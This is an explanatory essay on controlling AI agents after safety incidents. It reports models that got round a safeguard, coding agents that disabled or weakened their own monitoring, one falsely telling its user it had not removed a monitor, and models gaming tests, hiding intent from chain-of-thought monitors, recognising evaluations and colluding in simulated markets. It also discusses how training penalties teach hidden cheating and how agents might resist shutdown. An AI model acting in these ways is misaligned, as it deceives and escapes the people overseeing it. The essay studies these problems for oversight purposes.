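In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had corrected the long-running model that got round a safeguard. It paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and later adjusted it to interrupt less often. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over the next several weeks.

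The pause couldn't undo everything the model had done. OpenAI had quickly withdrawn the model's unauthorised submission to a public contest, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This caused no great harm, but if the submission had contained a customer's data, OpenAI could not have got it back.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but doubted that the repair had addressed the cause. Better memory and monitoring may make incidents rarer without changing the model's underlying tendency to break restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's few weeks without a serious incident are too little evidence to show whether that tendency has changed.

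OpenAI's next pauses affected research and training. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

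The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee.

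Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. By the end of August, however, Anthropic had announced that it was halting external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but weakened that commitment in February.

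A pause gives a developer time to make repairs, but it doesn't ensure that they work. OpenAI had strengthened its research environments before it had to pause training again because of the September incident.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

A stop that depends on an alert fails if the agent disables the alert. According to OpenAI, the two coding agents that weakened its monitoring in October 2026 both considered whether to preserve it, but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one of them later falsely told its user that it hadn't removed a monitor.

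OpenAI has also seen several cases of agents launching other software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The agents were still monitored, but the software they had launched was not. This matters for stopping agents as well as monitoring them, because *Human Control* (2023), a formal analysis of the shutdown problem, counts a system as shut down only when any agents it has created have shut down too.

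OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the two agents' behaviour. The agents may have misunderstood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it and look for justifications. To find out, OpenAI plans to run paired tests, repeat the agents' decisions from the same starting point and examine the models' internal activations. Clearer instructions may be enough to correct a misunderstanding, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring might find a way to interpret those instructions as permission too.

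OpenAI's fixes are the same whichever explanation is right. Help Net Security reports that the automated reviewer already required for internal use of Codex now looks specifically for attempts to disable the monitoring and blocks them. OpenAI also plans to require evidence that each type of work has adequate monitoring, and to automatically stop any work that doesn't.

The paying company could likewise have its gate close whenever the monitor stops reporting, so an agent that switched off the monitor would lose its access to the bank. The monitor would have to sign its reports to keep the agent from forging them.

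## What happens when misconduct is penalised in training?

An operator can pause an agent or withdraw its permissions, but changing how the agent tends to behave usually requires retraining. The obvious method is to lower the agent's reward whenever a monitor catches misconduct. This can make the agent more honest, but it can also teach the agent to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The outcome depends largely on how often the monitor catches the best-hidden misconduct.

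### From a flag to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a penalty from the score of every attempt that the monitor flags:

reward = task score − penalty × flag

The flag is 1 if the monitor reports misconduct and 0 if it doesn't. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

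Suppose the developer of the paying agent scores it on how quickly it clears invoices. Checking each invoice against its order earns 1. Skipping the check is faster and earns 1.5, but leaves an obvious gap in the record. Skipping the check and writing a false note that the order matched takes slightly longer and earns 1.4, but is much harder to notice. With a penalty of 1, four attempts might go like this:

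| Attempt | Task score | Flagged | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | No | 1 | +0.025 |
| Honest work | 1 | No | 1 | +0.025 |
| No check, no note | 1.5 | Yes | 0.5 | −0.475 |
| No check, false note | 1.4 | No | 1.4 | +0.425 |

Training on these attempts would discourage the obvious hack, but it would encourage the false note 17 times as strongly as either honest attempt. The agent doesn't have to understand the penalty or plan to avoid it, because training changes the odds of each behaviour directly. Training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, so if the agent never wrote a false note, the same penalty would push it towards honest work.

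### Detection times penalty

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled crime as a choice that depends on its expected costs and benefits. In the simplest version, where offenders care only about the average outcome, punishment deters a crime if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the crime

The same condition indicates which behaviour earns most in training, if the gain is the extra reward compared with honest work. Suppose the monitor catches the visible hack 90 percent of the time and the hidden hack, with its false note, 10 percent of the time. With a penalty F, the average rewards are

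honest work: 1

visible hack: 1.5 − 0.9F

hidden hack: 1.4 − 0.1F

Without a penalty, the visible hack earns the highest average reward. A penalty of 1 reduces that reward to 0.6, but the hidden hack still earns 1.3, more than honest work. If the agent switched entirely from the visible hack to the hidden one, the share of flagged attempts would fall from 90 to 10 percent. The developer might think the penalty had worked, although every attempt would still be a hack.

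At the monitor's current detection rate, honest work earns the most only if the penalty is above 4. With a penalty of 1, the monitor would have to catch the hidden hack more than 40 percent of the time.

False alarms make the problem harder. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of honest work, honest work earns 1 − 0.05F on average, and the penalty has to exceed 8. In general, if d is the detection rate for a hack, f is the false-alarm rate and g is the gain, honesty wins if

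(d − f) × F > g

If the monitor flags honest work as often as the hack, no penalty is large enough to deter the hack. A penalty above 20 would also be counterproductive, because honest work would then earn a negative reward on average and the agent would do better to leave every invoice unpaid.

### A test with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested such incentives on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

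A probe that read the model's activations served as the lie detector. Simulated reviewers valued a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is less than 1 whenever d is above one third, so a detector that caught 57 percent of lies should have been enough to discourage lying. Yet after GRPO training with such a detector, 93 percent of the model's answers were lies, compared with 8 percent after training with a detector that caught 95 percent.

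The simple calculation fails because 57 percent is an average over the lies in the original conversations. During training, the model found kinds of lies that the detector nearly always missed. To apply Becker's condition, a developer needs the detection rate for the best-hidden misconduct that the model can discover, which nobody is likely to know before training.

The training method also mattered. Cundy and Gleave tried DPO, in which the model learns from pairs of answers written in advance and so gets no feedback on which of its own lies escape detection. With a detector that caught 82 percent of lies, 15 percent of this model's answers were lies. They also penalised models for moving too far from an honest reference model. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90 percent of answers were undetected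 lies. Developers of reasoning models tend to use weak penalties.

Accepting more false alarms also improved detection. When Cundy and Gleave allowed the detector to flag 1 percent of truthful answers instead of 0.1 percent, it caught about 91 percent of lies instead of 68 percent. In their design, a careful reviewer checks every flagged answer, so truthful answers keep their reward. The paying agent's developer could protect honest work in the same way, if it could afford the reviewers.

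The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems, since the experiment used small models, simulated reviewers and one set of conversations. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across three model sizes, but they found that the model generally lied more when the reward system was better at telling detected lies from undetected ones. More capable systems might make this distinction more easily, although lie detectors also work better on larger models.

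### Penalising suspicious reasoning

When the monitor reads the chain of thought, the model can avoid a penalty by changing what it writes instead of what it does. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They gave a reasoning model partly written programs and told it to make all the automated tests pass, which it could do by writing working code or by tampering with the tests. GPT-4o monitored the model's reasoning, and the researchers lowered the model's reward whenever GPT-4o flagged an intention to cheat. They compared this model with one that received no penalty.

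The penalised model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly. But most of the cheating continued, and the monitor missed almost all of it because the model had learned to hide its intent. If the paying agent's developer penalised every mention of Birch's friendly emails, the agent might likewise keep paying Birch first without mentioning them.

Baker and colleagues let this monitor see only the model's reasoning, to study the effect of penalising that reasoning. A monitor that also read the code would probably have caught some of the hidden cheating. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against penalties based on the chain of thought alone, and weaker evidence against penalties in general. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models. Light pressure can improve a model, but developers would struggle to notice when the model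 began hiding its intent.

The same work includes an example of a better remedy, which is to fix the bugs that make cheating possible. While OpenAI was training another model, two ways of cheating spread to nearly all of its training tasks. The cheating fell sharply after the team fixed the bugs behind it. Fixing a bug removes the gain from cheating, so it works without a penalty and doesn't reward the model for hiding anything.

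OpenAI's later paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests that models can't easily disguise their reasoning at will, and treats this as reassuring for safety. The finding is less reassuring now that OpenAI has reported greater control in its newest models. It also doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues, because training can change what a model writes even if the model couldn't make the same change on request.

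### Reasoning graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded some chains of thought from several of its models during reinforcement learning. The graders, language models that score each attempt, could read the reasoning. OpenAI found the error with a new system that scans training runs for it, and concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Redwood Research staff read a draft of OpenAI's analysis, and one of them assessed it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

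OpenAI found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores they gave. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in varying amounts of training, and the properties it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model.

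The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern that the error had caused. The remaining concern is about things a model rarely writes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of trajectories. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of those, the model mentioned a goal of gaining power and the grader lowered its score. The share of all trajectories affected would be

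0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) OpenAI's comparisons could easily miss so small an effect, but over a very large training run the model might still learn not to mention the goal.

The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the error had suppressed such statements. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to cause damage, but developers would have lost an early warning about its goals. Outsiders can't calculate how strong the training pressure was, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret. According to Redwood Research, the published evidence wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

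Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' chains of thought to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had affected a much smaller part of Opus 4.6's training.

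Preventing these errors may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning informative. Rewarding a model only for its outputs can also change its chain of thought, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. According to the review of OpenAI's analysis, both effects plausibly matter more than the accident did.

### Training that reduced deception

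OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models directly against covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information that matters to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell in the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, from 13 to 0.4 percent and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent respectively. The tests covered more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training tasks.

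Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes the method in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The researchers gave the model a set of written principles, starting with a ban on covert actions and deception, and had it attempt the training tasks. They kept the attempts in which it acted honestly and reasoned from the principles, then trained it to imitate those attempts without seeing the principles. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only its actions, not its reasoning.

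In some training tasks, the model could succeed only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to decline and explain why. Others looked almost the same but had a legitimate solution, so the model couldn't earn a high reward by refusing everything.

This training probably worked better than Baker and colleagues' penalty partly because the model had no hidden way to cheat. The researchers knew the right response to each task and had tested the tasks for ways to cheat, so their detection rate in training was probably close to 100 percent. Developers can arrange this in artificial tasks, but it's much harder in real work.

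The improvement also lasted fairly well. Further training on programming tasks used more than 100 times as much computing power as the training against covert actions, yet the rate of such actions rose only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Some failures remained, including cases where a model cited a principle and then broke it.

The models may also have learned to recognise tests. After the training, they explicitly mentioned a test of honesty or alignment in about 5 percent of their chains of thought, which for o3 was roughly twice the earlier rate. The researchers edited some chains of thought to see whether such remarks affected behaviour. Removing the remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13 to 24 percent, and inserting them in other cases lowered it from 24 to 18 percent. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

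OpenAI's own test of deception in realistic chats showed a smaller improvement, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. This test used a different method, so the results aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand the difference. The problem of models recognising tests has since grown. In September 2026, the publication Transformer reported that Apollo had concluded that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that its low misbehaviour rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

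### Tests built from real failures

Developers can make their tests more realistic by building them from failures in real use, as OpenAI did with the long-running model it had paused. OpenAI says improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging, but the company gave no figures. It also added a new monitor before restoring access, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement came from the training.

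OpenAI's study of whether models respect warnings gives some further support for using tests this way. Models behaved differently in the test and in real use, but those with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of an agent even if it gives a poor estimate of how often either will misbehave.

A developer can build these tests only from failures it has noticed. If the paying agent used the visible and hidden hacks equally often, nine in ten of the incidents its monitor recorded would be visible hacks. Training on those incidents might do little to reduce hidden hacks. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, instead uses reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond. Complaints from suppliers could also reveal the paying agent's failures, since a supplier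 might notice a wrong payment that the monitor had accepted.

### When cheating spreads

If a monitor misses a hack, training may reinforce other misconduct along with it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. It considered harmful goals and pretended to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misconduct.

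Anthropic then tried to correct the model with further training based on human feedback. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. A developer who tested it only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

Changing the instructions worked better. When Anthropic told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, the model showed much less of other kinds of misconduct. Strict warnings against hacking made the other misconduct worse. The theory is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with deception and sabotage.

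If this is right, a ban with weak enforcement could be worse than no ban. Suppose the paying agent's instructions forbid false notes, but training rewards nine out of ten of them. The agent might learn to break rules in general as well as to write false notes.

Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting. Anthropic says it already uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop in case a hack goes undetected. The flaw still needs to be repaired, because the model can still learn the hack itself. In related work, Anthropic found that an effective instruction can be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

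### Monitors kept out of training

When a monitor is used to set penalties in training, its failure to flag misconduct later is weaker evidence that there is none, because training favours misconduct that the monitor misses. Developers therefore keep some monitors out of the reward and use them to check the results of training, as Anthropic does with its monitor for reward hacking and OpenAI with its misalignment monitor.

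Cundy and Gleave also recommend separate monitors, and their experiment suggests how a later check could help. The detector scored many of the lies it missed during training as more suspicious than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught many of them, though with more false alarms. For the paying agent, a check against the bank's records would probably be better, because the agent can't change those records by writing a more convincing note.

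Developers who keep a monitor out of training give up some of its potential benefit. A developer who does not penalise a model's reasoning, for example, misses the improvement that Baker and colleagues saw in their penalised model. Untrained reasoning may also contain text that is unfit for customers, so OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it up before customers see it. Building and running a second monitor also costs money.

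Even a monitor that never affects the reward can influence training indirectly. OpenAI uses misalignment flags to help decide whether to continue or change a training run, which favours models that the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose eight in ten training runs produce a dishonest agent, and a separate monitor flags three quarters of those agents and none of the honest ones. On average, the monitor then flags six of every ten agents, and two of the four that pass are dishonest. A developer who trains once and gives up if the agent is flagged has a 20 percent chance of ending up with a dishonest agent that passed, but the chance rises to 50 percent if the developer keeps retraining until an agent passes.

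This pressure is still much weaker than the pressure from penalising every attempt. The developer can reduce it further by looking for the cause of each alert, such as a flaw in a training task, instead of retraining until the alerts stop. The developer should also record how many versions failed before one passed, so an auditor can judge how much evidence the pass provides.

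## Can sanctions deter an AI agent or the people behind it?

A penalty in training changes a model whether or not the model understands it. A legal penalty is supposed to work in advance, through deterrence. Someone who expects a fine for an act, and would mind paying it, may decide against the act. Other sanctions work through incapacitation, which takes away the offender's ability to offend again. The prospect of prison may deter a burglar, but being in prison stops him from breaking into houses even if he doesn't mind being there.

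Incapacitation works even if an AI agent doesn't understand or respond to it. If a company withdraws a payments agent's permission to edit bank details, the agent can no longer edit them, even if it never learns why. A threat to withdraw the permission, however, works only if the agent takes it into account.

### What deterrence requires

A threat can deter an agent only if the agent values what it would lose, knows the rule, expects someone to detect a breach, and has a lasting identity and memory to which the sanction can attach. Most adults already meet these conditions, but an agent built on a language model may meet them only if someone arranges for it to.

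AI agents may not have a stake in money, and Kolt adds that by default they have none in their freedom or reputation either. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a penalty can deter a robot only if the objective its software maximises takes the penalty into account.

Kolt's footnotes also cite some counterarguments. Lawrence Solum noted in 1992 that corporations raise a similar problem. Fines still influence corporations because their owners and managers lose money, but an AI agent has no people inside it who would feel the loss. Other research that Kolt cites finds that some models seek power or try to preserve their goals. Such a model has something to lose, but a threat might lead it to hide its misconduct rather than stop.

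An operator can also use instructions to give the agent a reason to avoid penalties. If the company tells the paying agent to keep costs down, a fine for late payment gives it a reason to pay on time. The agent doesn't need any self-interest for this to work, but the penalty must affect the goal it was given. A fine that the company pays from a different budget might not affect the agent's behavior.

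Knowing the rule is the easiest condition to meet, since software can show the agent the rule before every action. Making the agent expect detection is harder. Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be far from the truth. An agent that recognises tests might expect detection in a test but not in real work. A company could tell its agent that someone checks every payment when an accountant checks one in twenty, but the agent would have less reason to believe this if it could read old records and see how few errors anyone had corrected.

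Many agents are hard to deter because they start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that an agent may be unaware of a sanction from an earlier interaction. Sanctions on such agents therefore have to be restrictions that software enforces, which makes them a form of incapacitation. The operator can also show the agent a record of its past penalties at the start of each session, so that it at least has the information.

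It is even harder to establish which agent a sanction applies to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a developer that clears the record of a sanctioned "Model A" by replacing it with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1 percent. No accepted standard determines when a modified agent counts as a new one. Copies also make sanctions less effective. If one of ten copies of the paying agent breaks a rule, suspending that copy leaves nine others running with the same tendencies.

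For these reasons, Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. That seems right for most agents today. Sanctions on the agent itself can still be useful, because many of them do not depend on deterrence.

### Types of sanction on agents

Idowu and colleagues distinguish penalties to an agent's score, limits on its capabilities and limits on its participation. The table adds deposits and reputation. It applies each sanction to the paying agent, assuming that this agent trades with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace.

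| Sanction | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Score penalty | The developer lowers the agent's reward for favouring a supplier | Training changes the agent's tendencies |
| Loss of a capability | The agent can no longer message suppliers' agents or use shared memory | Incapacitation |
| Lower reputation | Other agents give less weight to its offers | Incapacitation, and deterrence if the operator wants the business |
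| Forfeited deposit | The company loses 20,000 euros that it lodged with the marketplace | Deterrence, mainly of the company |
| Exclusion | The marketplace or the other agents refuse to deal with it | Incapacitation, and deterrence of the company |

Johnson's design for agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge shows how a reputation can work. Each agent's reputation is

r = α / (α + β)

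where α and β both start at 1. A good outcome, such as an accepted contribution, adds to α, and a bad outcome or a sanction adds to β. If each outcome adds 1, an agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones has a reputation of 9/12, or 0.75. Six more bad outcomes would reduce it to 0.5, which is also what a newcomer starts with. Below that, the agent or its operator would do better to discard the identity and return under a new name. Johnson's design makes this less attractive by giving newcomers the minimum voting weight and no right to review others' work until they have built up a history.

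In a simulation with 100 agents showing seven types of behaviour, this design was somewhat better than a simple majority vote at accepting only sound contributions. With a moderate number of bad agents, its precision was 0.826, compared with 0.791 for the majority vote. Under harsher conditions, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740. Part of the gain came from weighting votes by reputation, probably because this gave unreliable agents less influence. The result is therefore better evidence for incapacitation than for deterrence.

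Johnson's design also includes graduated sanctions, an idea associated with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She studied how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, and found that communities whose arrangements last usually punish a first offence lightly and repeat offences more severely. This approach suits AI agents because a first offence is often a malfunction, and Johnson proposes a separate procedure for agents that are broken rather than hostile. But the simulation did not test the graduated sanctions, because no agent triggered them.

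A deposit avoids two of the problems with identity. The marketplace already holds the money, so it doesn't have to find the operator after an offence, and an operator who returns under a new name has to pay a new deposit. If the marketplace detects one breach in four, a deposit of 20,000 euros deters breaches that would gain the operator less than 5,000 euros. A larger deposit deters more breaches but ties up money that honest operators could use.

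Severe sanctions can also deter useful behaviour. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents facing heavy penalties for collusion may avoid legitimate cooperation. The paying agent might stop telling suppliers' agents when to expect payment, in case a monitor mistook the messages for collusion.

### A simulated market with enforceable fines

In *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether enforceable sanctions reduce misconduct by language-model agents. They had pairs of models run competing firms in a simulated market. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents in such a market tend to divide it between them, although they aren't told to and can't talk to each other.

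Each firm makes two products, A and B, and decides every round how much of each to produce. This is a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. In Lin and colleagues' version, the price of each product is

price = 100 − total quantity / 2

Suppose that one firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and that the other firm has the opposite costs. If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, both make both products. Each product then sells for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more a round, at customers' expense.

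The agents' instructions told them to maximise their firm's long-run profit. They could see recent prices, quantities and profits, and they kept written plans and lessons from one round to the next. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- In the ungoverned regime, the agents had no rules about competition.
- In the "constitutional" regime, their instructions prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. The text mentioned possible monitoring but no specific penalty.
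- In the "institutional" regime, software looked for signs of coordination each round and imposed sanctions under rules fixed in advance.

The sanctions began with a warning, followed by fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The final sanction was suspension, for example for five rounds, during which the firm produced nothing. A firm that went back to competing earned a credit after two consecutive rounds of improvement, which lowered its fine by one level. Every round, each agent received a notice with its current status, any penalties, advice on how to recover and the other firm's status. The detector used fixed formulas instead of a language model, and the software logged every sanction in a record that it could add to but not change.

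Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the fines to meet essentially Becker's condition, that the chance of a sanction times its cost should be at least the gain from colluding. In the example above, a 35 percent fine on a profit of $1,800 costs $630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it more than 56 percent of the time. With a 100 percent fine, that threshold falls to about 20 percent.

The main outcome was a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised in one product and how concentrated each product's production was, compared with normal competition. If the firms in the example divided the market completely, they would be in tier 4. The table gives results for 90 runs in each regime.

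| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including the three in which a model faced a copy of itself. The written prohibition had mixed effects. When both firms used Grok-4 Fast, it lowered the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini the tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude prohibitions alone don't reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. The Grok result suggests a prohibition can still help with some models.

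### Fines, reminders or both?

The sanctions worked, but perhaps mainly because the agents seem to have adjusted after a warning or a fine, rather than because of the threat alone. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and at least one of these occurred in 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. If the threat alone had been enough, the software would rarely have had to carry it out. Adjusting after a sanction is still a kind of deterrence, but it requires an offence first.

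The notices may also have worked as instructions, since they included advice to diversify across products and a count of the rounds the agents had spent doing so. The agents might have followed this advice even without fines. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test one regime with the same notices but no fines, and another with fines but less advice. Without these tests, the result supports the combination of monitoring, advice and sanctions, but is weaker evidence that the threat of fines deterred the agents.

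The detector and the outcome measure also used much the same statistics. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. A firm had to bring it down to 0.65 or less before it could get relief from penalties. The average under sanctions works out at about 0.63, just inside the limit. This would be expected if agents stopped reducing concentration once the penalties stopped, though it may be a coincidence, and an average can hide large differences between runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

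The fall in profits doesn't settle how much customers gained either, because the fines themselves reduced profits.

The statistical evidence is strong if each of the 90 runs counts separately, but runs with the same models have much in common. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treated each pairing as a single observation, the probability of such a consistent result by chance was about 3 percent, the lowest figure their test can give with six pairings.

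The experiment was also designed to meet the conditions for deterrence. Fines counted against the agents' goal, the agents received reminders of the rules, a detector ran every round, and each agent kept its memory and identity for the whole run. Any of these conditions may be missing for real agents. The experiment's market, which had two firms and no contracts, private messages or new competitors, was also much easier to police than a real one.

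### Does the size of the penalty matter?

If penalties deter agents, changing the penalty should change their behavior. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose their fines after pilot runs and then kept them fixed, so their main results don't show whether smaller fines would have worked as well.

There is better evidence that penalties deter simpler learning programs. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) with pricing agents that learn by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the discussion of interruptions. The agents learned to collude when nothing stopped them. When the researchers added a penalty for prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, eventually approaching zero. But this penalty was part of the formula by which the agents learned, whereas a language model that reads about a fine in its instructions may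 ignore it.

Kolt cites an informal test in which the data scientist Max Woolf offered ChatGPT tips to see whether its writing improved. Woolf found the results inconclusive. The test is weak evidence about deterrence in any case, since the model had no way to receive or spend the money.

A more useful experiment would give agents the same notices but vary the fine and the chance of detection independently. An agent that compared only average outcomes would treat a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine like a 50 percent chance of a $200 fine. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Language models learned from human writing and might share this tendency, but an operator shouldn't rely on it without testing.

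### Norms that agents learn from each other

Sanctions can also come from other agents. In a 2022 study by Raphael Köster and colleagues, simulated agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble learning which kind of berry caused the harm. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo and other agents punished offenders. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the group's results further because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules.

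Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn what their group disapproves of. Each agent could see every punishment and used this record to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged without anyone writing them down, and in some conditions they helped the group cooperate.

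This suggests how agents from different companies might come to follow common rules when nobody has authority over all of them. But the precedent is limited because these agents learned their norms through long training. A language-model agent in ordinary use doesn't change its parameters when another agent refuses to deal with it. The agent can take the refusal into account later only if someone records it in the agent's memory.

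Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest going further by training models on the record of sanctions. This could teach models to compete fairly in general, but it could also teach them to collude in ways the detector misses. The penalties described in the previous section had a similar effect, teaching models to lie and hack in ways that escaped detection.

Nothing ensures that agents learn good norms, either. The taboo on harmless berries spread, as the useful one did. Törnberg notes that the agents in the July 2026 breach developed shared conventions and divided up their work, which helped them pursue aims their developer had never assigned.

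### Giving AI systems something to lose

If AI agents have nothing to lose, the law could give them something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose doing this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They are mainly concerned with future systems that have goals of their own and enough power to threaten people.

Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both prefer peace to mutual attack. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and a mutual attack is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (5 rather than 3) or attacks (1 rather than 0). Now suppose AI systems can own property and enforce contracts, which lets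 people trade with them, and this trade adds 3 to the value of peace for each side. Peace is then worth 6, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

With these invented numbers, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The argument also holds only if trade stays valuable to both sides. An AI system that could produce everything it needed, and take what it wanted without much risk, would lose little by ending trade.

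The argument is less useful to a company with an ordinary agent. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI program with its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it acted for somebody else. The paying agent can't take a bribe now because it has nowhere to put the money. If it had an account and valued the balance, a supplier could pay it to be moved to the front of the queue. Kolt adds that an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. So measures that make an agent easier to punish could also give it new reasons to misbehave.

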